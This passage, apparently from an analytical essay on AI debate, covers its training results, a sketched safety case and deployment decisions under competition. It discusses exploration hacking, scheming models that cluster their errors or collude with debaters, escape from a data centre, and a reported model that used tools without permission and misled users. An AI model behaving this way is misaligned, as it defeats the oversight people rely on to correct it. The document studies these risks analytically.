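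### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and the reverse. Bob stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40 per cent, and they found no clear cycles in which old strategies returned. Play had therefore settled, at least roughly. But the test compares only strategies that training had found, so it would not reveal a better argument that neither debater ever tried.

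Even when the result was stable, Alice gave false answers to a quarter of the problems, partly because some were too hard for her. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train Bob, and he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he progressed slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

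It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from competition. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) describes a substitute for training that uses less compute. It samples many solutions and critiques from a fixed model and favours those the judge scores highest. Adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate on programming and formal proofs, where selecting by the judge's score alone had made them less accurate. Selecting the strongest critiques had no measurable benefit. Rebuttals helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary trials that a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no critic, and they call joint training essential. Best-of-n selection can only pick arguments that the model already makes occasionally, so a fixed critic may suffice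 until the proposer learns to exploit it.

Computing the best play directly can separate the quality of the game from the quality of the training. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* does this for a game in which a weak classifier must identify a picture from 4 of its 36 squares, and the players choose which squares it sees. With a fixed classifier, accuracy under consultancy, where a single adviser chooses the squares, fell as the adviser grew stronger, while accuracy under debate stayed level. However, debate was barely better than showing random squares. When the classifier could learn how the players chose their squares, debate and consultancy worked about equally well. In this game, having an opponent mainly prevented the judge from being exploited and did not enable it to decide more than it otherwise could.

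Prover-estimator debate, whose guarantee relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium, has had one small test with trained models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used models with one to eight billion parameters and updated the estimator more often than the prover, so that it could respond to the prover's moves. They conclude that the incentives in the theorem do not carry over to training. But their smallest prover, which they examined most closely, hardly changed during training, and the estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve. The models failed to learn the game, so the experiment is weak evidence about what successful training would produce.

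A dominant strategy may be easier to learn, although none of these experiments compares games that have one with games that don't. In prover-estimator debate, lying can bring Alice a higher reward than honesty as long as Bob's probabilities are poor. Training then rewards the lie until Bob adapts, and Alice may switch to another lie that he is not ready for. In the sampling protocol of Li and colleagues, if Alice has a suitable argument and the judge is accurate, no lie can bring a higher reward than honesty, even at the start of training. Bob follows a fixed calculation, so Alice does not have to learn against a changing opponent.

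The difference in reward may still be very small, since a lie may lose only one debate in 64 when ρ is 4 and there are three levels. If the judge errs more often than this protocol tolerates, which is about 1.5 per cent of the time, lying can earn more reward than honesty in the worst case, and more training would only make Alice better at choosing questions the judge gets wrong.

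## Safety cases that combine proofs, experiments and assumptions

A developer who wants to use a system trained by debate has to combine theorems about the debate game, experiments on training and evidence about the judge into one argument. A safety case is one format for this argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did.

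In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for debate. It is for a hypothetical system and leaves gaps where the evidence does not exist yet.

### An AI researcher in an offline data centre

The system is a model that is slightly more capable than people and does AI research inside the company that built it. A typical task, such as choosing a caching rule for a software agent, would take a person 5 to 15 days. One copy of the model advises staff in conversation and cannot run code. Another copy works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send it questions, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The main danger is that the model sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

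The argument that it will not do so has four main claims.

| Claim | Support | Kind of support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium | Proof that efficient strategies exist, training curves, a future test for withheld arguments | Proof and experiment, with an assumption in the largest gap |
| 2. At such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Proof that debate reproduces the result of the full procedure M, trial debates to test the judge | Proof, plus assumptions about M and the judge |
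| 3. In use, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε | Continued training on debates about the system's work | Assumption that this training works as designed |
| 4. An error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation | Assumption about what harm requires, plus arithmetic |

Buhl and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but they say a real safety case should preferably use probabilities. If a developer were 90 per cent confident in each claim, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two claims ever fail together, to 90 per cent, if they always fail together.

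### Whether training has gone far enough

Buhl and colleagues make what they call an asymptotic guarantee, an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. Approximate alignment here means that the system nearly always gives correct answers. A theorem about equilibria links performance to alignment. The guarantee is conditional because the theorem does not cover how close a particular training run has come to an equilibrium.

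The first claim therefore needs three kinds of evidence. First, a proof has to show that debaters of realistic size can reach an equilibrium. The theorem on prover-estimator debate, which appeared after the sketch, partly shows this, but the size it allows Bob grows very quickly with the number of sub-claims. Second, developers have to check from the rewards that training has levelled off. The hard part is the third, showing that the debaters stopped improving because no better strategy exists.

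Suppose Alice reports that a new training method works, and Bob can tell that she tuned it on the test data. If Bob exploration hacks by never raising the objection, the judge never rewards him for it, and the training curve levels off just as it would if there were no objection to raise. An exploration guarantee would be evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward by not trying such arguments.

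Buhl and colleagues list several early ideas for getting one. Developers could draw many answers from a model they trust and use the best ones to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. They could also keep training Bob while holding Alice fixed. If her reward then falls sharply, Bob has found an argument that the joint training missed. If it doesn't fall, the evidence is weaker, because a Bob who withheld an argument during joint training may keep withholding it. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new methods for examining the inside of a model.

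They still prefer this problem to the more common one of showing that a model is not scheming, because scheming is hard to define. An exploration guarantee is about the reward a model could have earned but did not, which is measurable.

Training can also get stuck in a poor strategy by accident, without any exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues rank this as a lesser obstacle than exploration hacking, but admit that the ranking is mostly a hunch. As evidence that training can find an equilibrium, they cite fast algorithms for Stackelberg games that are small enough to write out as a table. A debate between language models is too large for that. Kenton and colleagues have since seen play settle in a real training run, though only among the strategies that training had found.

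### Where good human input enters

The second claim requires that debate give nearly the same result as the full procedure M, and that M's results be mostly true. The first requirement calls for a proof, which the theorem on prover-estimator debate now provides for arguments that meet its stability condition. Whether M's results are mostly true depends on facts outside the debate game.

M could give false results even with a perfect judge. Some truths, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which project is promising, may have no convincing step-by-step argument. A false conclusion might also rest on a term whose meaning changes between sub-claims, as with "the iceberg". Prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination to expose this, but Buhl and colleagues hope that someone will combine the two.

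The assumption of good human input requires that systematic errors stay within some limit, both in people and in the model that imitates them during training. These errors can add up. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of a certain kind of question, and the model departs from their answers on another 1 per cent, the trained judge can be wrong on 2 per cent. In the worst case, that is more than the sampling protocol tolerates with ρ = 4 and three levels.

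To assess the human judge, Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on questions with known answers, and checks for known biases on other questions. They concede that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check, that unknown biases would go unnoticed, and that nobody knows what level of error is low enough. They also worry that the model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Tests showing that the model is incapable of such deception would help, but a model that is a capable judge might fail them.

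They expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. They chose AI research as the setting partly because they expected people to have fewer systematic biases there, and they left out questions that involve value judgements. The choice of setting now looks less safe, because the system's tasks in the sketch include alignment research, and Bowkis and colleagues have since argued that people systematically misjudge parts of that work.

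The assumption formally belongs to the second claim, but the other claims depend on it too. An exploration guarantee is useful only if the reward is sound, because a debater that explores thoroughly will find the arguments that exploit a judge's bias. The continued training in the third claim and the final check on each paper use the same judge, so a systematic error by the judge could undermine several parts of the case at once.

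Holland and colleagues argue that even a perfect judge of correctness is not enough, because a correct verdict does not limit what else the transcript conveys to the judge. Similarly, a research paper can mislead its readers without containing a false statement. Buhl and colleagues reduce this risk by having the debate cover the agent's individual actions as well as the finished paper, but they think other methods might be needed for steps that are harmless individually but harmful together.

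### Keeping the error rate down in use

A model that behaved well in training may behave differently in use, either because the tasks have changed or because it only pretended to be aligned. The sketch addresses both problems with online training, which continues while the system is in use. Every answer and action goes to debate, and the developers update the model after every *k* steps, using the same rewards as before.

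As a further check on the finished paper, a separate version of the model debates whether the paper contains false claims, and staff use it only if it passes all *n* debates. Repeating the debate makes a false paper much less likely to pass by chance, but does not stop one whose flaw the judge always misses. Buhl and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out over training. In this check, however, they can lead staff to reject sound papers, as in the sampling protocol, which makes the system less useful but not more dangerous.

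Online training corrects mistakes after they happen, so it works only in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes setting, where a few decisions can do only a little damage. If L is the largest loss from any single decision, the setting is low-stakes when L*k*, the largest possible loss between two updates, is small compared with the total value at stake.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a fuller version of their case could bound the total loss over T decisions by a multiple of Lk√T + Lε′T. Divided by T, the first term becomes Lk/√T, the average loss from adapting to new conditions, which shrinks as the system makes more decisions. The second becomes Lε′, which stays the same however long training continues. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, L is enormous and a small ε′ offers little protection.

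### How many errors it takes to do harm

The fourth claim compares the number of errors the system is likely to make with Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as it could if the model were trying to cause harm. They assume this because the remaining errors may be exactly those that a scheming model has learned the judge cannot catch.

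If the agent took 10,000 actions in one run and erred on 0.1 per cent of them, it would make 10 errors on average. The sketch contains no such figures, but they show how much depends on Z.

| Errors needed for harm (Z) | Chance of harm if errors are independent | Highest possible chance if only the average is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.995% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 50% |
| 30 | about 1 in 4 million | 33% |
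| 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

If harm needs 30 errors, the error rate looks perfectly acceptable in the middle column. If one error is enough, harm is almost certain.

The last column uses only the average, which is all that an average-case theorem bounds. An agent that makes no errors in 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth still averages 10 per run, but in that one run it can carry out a plan that needs hundreds of bad actions. A scheming model would have good reason to concentrate its errors this way. Buhl and colleagues regard the calculation as straightforward once developers have a probability distribution for the error rate. Getting that distribution is harder, because developers would need evidence that errors do not cluster. Online training breaks up a cluster only if the debates detect it.

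The regular resets are meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. Without them, a plan that needs 30 errors would become possible after about three runs. The protection fails if the agent interferes with the reset. It could also fail if separate copies reason so similarly that they coordinate without communicating.

The value of Z depends on the kind of harm. Buhl and colleagues consider three dangers: sabotaged research, malicious code hidden in the output, and escape from the data centre. They work through only sabotaged research, where a high Z is plausible because a false paper has to survive many checks. An escape might take only a few steps. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the incident that developers should not rely solely on sandboxing (confining a model to a closed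 environment) to contain highly capable models. The sketch assumes that its offline data centre is secure enough, but the incident makes that assumption harder to accept without separate evidence.

In a high-stakes setting, where Z is 1, keeping the chance of harm over 10,000 actions below 1 per cent would require an error rate of about one in a million. Buhl and colleagues suggest two ways this might be manageable. Developers could use debate to check many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, instead of correcting the agent afterwards. People might also rarely misjudge the most severe errors, so that only harmless ones get through. The researchers are far from confident in either idea. They think the sketch is best used for early systems that do alignment research under careful restrictions, before developers build systems in which a single error would be unacceptable.

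They also judged in 2025 that the argument was not strong with existing techniques. They suggested combining it with independent evidence, such as tests that tempt a model to misbehave, so that the case does not depend on one flawed argument.

### The safety cases developers are writing

As of early December 2026, no developer appears to have published a safety case that relies on debate, though several have moved towards other kinds of safety cases.

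OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that the documentation must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

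The sketch covers a system in use, while OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The sketch is meant to show that training makes the system honest. OpenAI also tries to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, but it relies heavily on barriers and monitoring in case the model misbehaves anyway, because, as the company said in its November statement, it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

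OpenAI's review process resembles a debate in which people play all the roles. 卜 reports that a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. These leaders have to weigh the whole argument, however long and technical it is, whereas recursive debate is meant to spare the judge that task. Unlike debate, the process also has no theorems behind it, so its reliability depends on how good the critic and the reviewers are.

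By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside assessors to complement them, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine four claims of its own:

- training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
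- the models have not attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it

The first of these comes closest to the sketch, because it also concerns what training rewards. Apollo will investigate this through training data, records and experiments, whereas Buhl and colleagues want a theorem that establishes it for every equilibrium of the game. Apollo's approach does not require a model of the human judge, but its conclusions will apply only to the AI models it examines.

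Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a finished safety case. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The support for these claims includes experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training processes and an alignment assessment. None of the claims is about debate. The sketch starts from the more pessimistic premise that its system is capable of causing serious harm, so the argument has to show that the system will not.

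Both companies now want such assessments to be generally required. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor a model.

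Monitoring could also help with the largest gap in the debate sketch, which is that exploration hacking is hard to detect. Developers could catch it when a debater writes down a plan to withhold an argument. This works only as long as models reveal such plans, and InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

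## Whether "we could do no better" justifies deployment

The host of AXRP asked Barnes how anyone could know that a debate protocol that works for human players is good enough for training powerful AI systems. She hoped to offer more than a report that people had tried and failed to break the rules, such as principled reasons why the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy. But she thought the assurance would mostly amount to "well we can't do any better" rather than "actually yes, we should trust this".

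Barnes was predicting what the evidence would look like, and did not claim that it would justify deployment. But the safety case for debate still has large gaps, and a developer who wants to use a debate-trained system might turn her prediction into an argument:

1. Oversight of very capable AI systems depends on human judgement at some point.
2. Debate uses human judgement at least as well as any other available method.
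3. So no available method would give developers better grounds for trusting such a system.
4. If no available method gives better grounds for trusting a system, developers may deploy it.
5. So developers may deploy a system trained by debate.

A defender of step 2 could appeal to what people can manage in a fair debate, an ideal of informed judgement, a theorem, or the weakness of current practice, but step 4 needs a separate defence.

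### A fair debate as a minimum test

Barnes said that debate first interested her because it seemed to capture the best that people can expect to do. If two equally matched agents argue and people do not favour the truth even slightly, she said, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall". On this view, people who fail this test will fail under any other method too.

Passing the test would not make debate reliable. If each judge independently had a 51 per cent chance of siding with the truth, a majority vote of about 13,500 judges would be right 99 per cent of the time, but voting does not correct errors that the judges share. In the experiments with human judges, average accuracy after a debate ranged from about 52 to 88 per cent. People therefore seem to favour the truth on average, but they may not do so on every kind of question.

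Failing the test also probably wouldn't rule out every other method. Debate is unusually demanding in one respect, because a dishonest debater can steer the judge towards the questions people get wrong. An auditor who draws questions at random meets them only as often as they occur, so people who judge debates poorly could still be useful auditors. They could also look up records or check whether a forecast came true, which takes little skill at weighing arguments.

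The test also leaves out methods that do not depend mainly on human judgement, such as computer-checked proofs and techniques for examining the inside of a model. In 2019, Irving suggested combining debate with such techniques, so that Bob could show the judge that Alice had made a claim for a malicious reason. Barnes also thought debate needed a supplement, because a model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout training but that it cannot justify in a debate without going back through the training data. For this kind of knowledge she looked to imitative generalisation, another of Christiano's ideas, so even she did not think debate was the best use of human judgement for all of a model's knowledge.

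### What people would conclude if they knew enough

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Irving described the aim as doing what humans want, "even if we understood all of the consequences". He connected this with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. Nobody can think through every argument, so debate is supposed to find the ones that matter most.

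His example was a hiring experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with pairs of CVs that were identical except that one name sounded white and the other black. The CVs with white-sounding names got significantly more calls back. In a debate, an AI system could warn the person assessing a CV to ignore the name and look at education and experience. Most employers would presumably accept the correction, so their original judgement counts as a mistake by their own standards.

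The reflective standard fills a gap in the theorems, which define the correct answer by what the judge actually says. Under this standard, the judge can be wrong, and an error is a judgment they would admit was wrong after hearing the relevant arguments.

But the standard does not show how close a debate comes to meeting it. Irving called it "a limiting state or a goal", and did not expect anyone to reach it. The hiring debate comes closer only if a debater mentions the bias and the judge takes the warning seriously. The standard may also allow more than one answer. If people's final views depend on the order in which they hear the arguments, two careful debates could reach opposite conclusions, each of which its own judge would endorse.

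Other methods aim at the same ideal. In amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano, people break a question into smaller ones, AI systems answer those, and people combine the answers. Irving saw an advantage for debate, because a debater can raise a sub-question that reveals people's bias when they would never ask it themselves because they don't suspect they are biased. This is a good reason to rank debate above basic amplification, but not above a team of experts with six months to study the question, who might come closer to the ideal on the few decisions that matter most.

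Irving also worried that the model imitating the judge might need human-level ability. Developers would then have to align it before they could use it to align the debaters, which would bring back the original problem. He hoped judging would turn out to be easier than debating, but regarded the issue as unresolved.

Three years later, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving told Filan that he was looking for a protocol whose answers "we endorse after reflection", and that it was still mostly uncertain whether debate would work. He had changed his mind about the 2018 rules, under which only the machines spoke, because he thought judges need to ask questions and say what they currently think in case they have misunderstood. By 2022, then, there was a known way to improve on the best protocol available in 2018. A developer who claims nothing better exists should therefore also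 consider waiting, especially while research on the protocol is moving quickly.

### A proof that nothing does better

Li and colleagues provide the most rigorous support for step 2. They prove that no protocol with black-box access to the judge can work with substantially fewer questions than theirs. This rules out many competing protocols, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

The theorem ranks protocols by the number of questions they need, not by how well they withstand the judge's mistakes. A protocol that asks ten times as many questions but withstands more systematic errors would rank lower but be safer to use. The theorem also does not cover a different argument for the same conclusion, evidence from outside the debate, or a decision to leave the question to people.

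Optimality can even count against deployment. If the smallest possible number of human answers is still more than a developer can collect, a better black-box protocol will not solve the problem. Similarly, the efficiency of a clinical trial is no reason to prescribe the drug, since a trial may use the fewest patients that statistics allow and still show that the drug is dangerous.

### Worse methods already in use

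A more practical defence of step 2 compares debate with what developers do now. Ordinary training on human feedback has no opponent to point out an answer's flaws. In a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a model learned to deceive the judge unless it faced a critic. This supports the defence, but it is only moderate evidence about research tasks with human judges, because the experiment used mathematics problems and an AI judge.

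But developers do not rely on ratings alone. They also restrict what a model can reach, monitor its actions and bring in outside evaluators. The useful comparison is therefore between these measures with and without debate. Debate could easily strengthen them enough to be worth adding, but they might still not be strong enough for a particular use.

A better method can also increase total risk if developers respond by relying on the system more. If debate halves the rate of harmful errors per task, but a developer then lets the system do ten times as many tasks without review, the expected number of harmful errors rises fivefold.

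Irving acknowledged a related problem in his conversation with Filan. Methods like debate make AI systems more capable as well as easier to supervise, because they let developers get powerful behaviour out of weak human feedback. He thought the work was justified if it helped human understanding keep pace with the systems, but accepted that it risked speeding up their development. A comparison of debate with current training leaves out this risk if it treats the speed of development as fixed.

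### Best available and good enough

Even if all four defences of step 2 succeeded, step 4 would not follow. Suppose three oversight methods would leave a 10, 20 and 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. The first is the best available, and it would also be the best if the chances were one, two and five in a million. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the deployment decision should differ. To make that decision, a developer needs an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. The options also have to include not deploying the system, or deploying it only for certain tasks.

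The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, treats the two questions separately. Employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's framework in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) combines this rule with an upper limit on risk.

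| Yearly risk of death to an individual | HSE's position | What "nothing safer is available" can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Intolerable whatever the benefits, save in exceptional circumstances | Nothing, because the activity must change or stop |
| Between those limits and about 1 in a million | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | Part of the evidence that the employer has done enough |
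| Below about 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Very little, because the risk is already low |

The argument that "we could do no better" is therefore legitimate only for risks in the middle row. An employer who can show that every safer option costs far too much has met the main requirement for those risks. For a risk in the top row, the same evidence shows only that the employer does not yet know how to do the work safely.

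HSE's figures do not transfer directly to AI. They concern one person's yearly risk of death, often from hazards with long accident records, and no comparable record exists for debate-trained systems. An accident that could kill many people at once also needs a stricter test than individual risk provides. The order of HSE's questions does transfer, with the upper limit first and the comparison of precautions second. A developer who cannot estimate the risk cannot show that it is below any limit. The best-available argument does not help, because it contains no estimate.

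Under HSE's rule, limiting an activity is one way to reduce its risk. The same is true of AI, which can be deployed in many ways short of full release. Irving said in 2019 that he would not put a human-level system straight into tasks such as driving, which require split-second reactions. He preferred slower tasks that leave a minute to question the system or let it debate its answer. A developer could also start with work that a computer can check, or with an offline system in which no single error can do much damage. The safety case sketch covers an offline system because, where one error could be catastrophic, the tolerable error rate is only about one in a million.

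### When others will deploy anyway

The strongest reply is that if competitors will release their systems whatever a company does, holding back may leave the world no safer. It may even make the world less safe by giving more influence to the least careful developers. Anthropic took this position in its 2026 policy, warning that the developers with "the weakest protections would set the pace" while responsible ones lost the ability to do safety research, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

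This reply applies the limit to the total risk instead of the risk of one system. Suppose competitors' systems carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and the company's own would add an independent 2 per cent. The total risk is 10 per cent if the company abstains and 11.8 per cent if it deploys and its competitors carry on as before, so abstaining lowers the risk slightly. Deployment lowers the total only if the company's presence brings the risk from competitors' systems below about 8.2 per cent, by drawing users away from them, sharing safety research or raising standards across the industry.

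Releasing a model adds almost no risk if people can already do the same harm with another company's model. A criminal who can already misuse one model, for example, gains little from a second model of the same kind. This argument is much less plausible for the danger that debate is meant to address. If a company's own system would sabotage research, the existence of a competitor's system does not remove that risk.

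Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, appeals to the company's influence over other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic set out to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He describes a "race to the top" in which job candidates tell other companies which safety practices made them choose Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in the practices. He admits a tension in this strategy, because being ahead gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

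The commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy draws others into the race towards superintelligence as well as the race towards better practices. That is a bad trade if even the best practices are "woefully inadequate". As with methods, a company's practices can be the best available and still not be good enough.

The reply also creates a problem when everybody uses it. Three companies can each deploy because the other two are going to. Each is right about the others, yet the total risk may be higher than any of them would choose. The argument leaves out the option of an agreement or a law that binds all three. AI companies themselves now ask for one. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's view that shared standards are essential to keep careful developers from falling behind. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,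 has proposed that developers agree on a common limit on capability until they can monitor their models better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

Until such rules exist, a single company faces the choice the reply describes, and in some cases deployment may be the less dangerous option. But the company would have to show that its deployment reduces the risk from others by more than it adds. That is a claim about markets and politics, and the debate theorems have no bearing on it. If the claim is true, it justifies deploying a system with any form of oversight that is sufficiently better than the competitors', whether or not that oversight is debate.

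### A safety setting fixed by competition

Competition can also affect the design of a protocol. In Irving's proposal for handling systematic errors, Bob may overwrite a fraction ε of the judge's answers. Raising ε protects against more of the judge's mistakes, but it also increases the number of true conclusions that Alice cannot defend. Developers would like to set ε just above people's real error rate, but they do not know what that rate is.

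One participant in the discussion of the UK AISI essay suggests choosing a field of work, such as AI safety research, raising ε until the system starts to have trouble making progress, and then lowering ε slightly. The participant concedes that this option "isn't amazing", but expects that developers will have to do the same with many safety settings that reduce capability.

The procedure has the advantage of making developers take as much protection as they can get without losing much usefulness. But it doesn't show whether that protection is enough. In the example with 99 equally weighted papers, suppose that most true conclusions in one field have 66 supporting papers. Alice keeps her majority if Bob overwrites 16 answers, so ε can rise to about 16 per cent. In another field, most true conclusions have 55 supporting papers. Alice then keeps her majority only if she loses no more than five,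 so ε has to stay at about 5 per cent.

If people misjudge 8 per cent of papers in both fields, only the setting in the first field covers their mistakes, but the developers would see a useful system in both. The protection is also weaker where it matters most, in the field where fewer mistakes can reverse a conclusion.

Pressure from rivals could lower ε further. A system that makes steady progress at 5 per cent may look too slow once a competitor's system works faster at 2 per cent. If its developers match the competitor's setting, ε falls even though people have not become any more accurate.

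This way of choosing ε resembles the middle row of HSE's framework without the top one. The developers reduce risk until doing more becomes too burdensome, but nothing stops them from going ahead if the remaining risk is intolerable. They also stop reducing risk sooner than HSE's rule would allow, because a precaution that begins to slow the work may still be far from grossly disproportionate.

Setting a minimum value for ε would repair the first defect. Suppose experiments showed that people misjudge at most 4 per cent of questions of a certain kind. Developers could then require ε to be at least 4 per cent, and adjust it for usefulness only above that level. If the system was no longer useful at 4 per cent, they would not use it for those questions. But researchers have not yet measured how often people misjudge the questions that trained debaters would bring.

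### Two company decisions

Two decisions from 2026 show how developers handle limits under competition. Neither involved debate.

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old version defined capability levels, set out the safeguards each would require to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. It was structured as a limit on risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises the main change as Anthropic no longer promising to withhold a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has released one first. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science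 officer, said unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision, including where other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of his post recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If a company can drop a limit when competitors reach it, outsiders cannot rely on that limit when it matters most.

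Anthropic does not seem to have restored the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has the appendix on competitors. Yet on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause of its own. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

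So a company that had argued against unilateral commitments was willing to slow down unilaterally. This is consistent, because a voluntary delay leaves the company free to decide when to stop and when to resume. But the delay weakens the claim that restraint is impossible while competitors continue. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares even rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build. Zvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that safe AI was impossible.

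OpenAI's decision in September looks more like a developer enforcing a limit. The day before its developer conference, the company cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met obstacles. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the model sometimes tried to use tools without permission and was more likely than before to mislead users about its actions.

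OpenAI treated withholding the model as an option even though it had competitors at the time. But it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so withholding the new model was much cheaper than having no product at all. The new model had also done worse than its predecessor on some safety measures, so simply comparing the two might have led to the same decision without any fixed limit. In a November statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said that it had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

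GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear to have come out since, and Exame still described it as abandoned on 23 November. Origo reports that OpenAI may use its base for further training, so later models could inherit its abilities and would need to pass the same tests.
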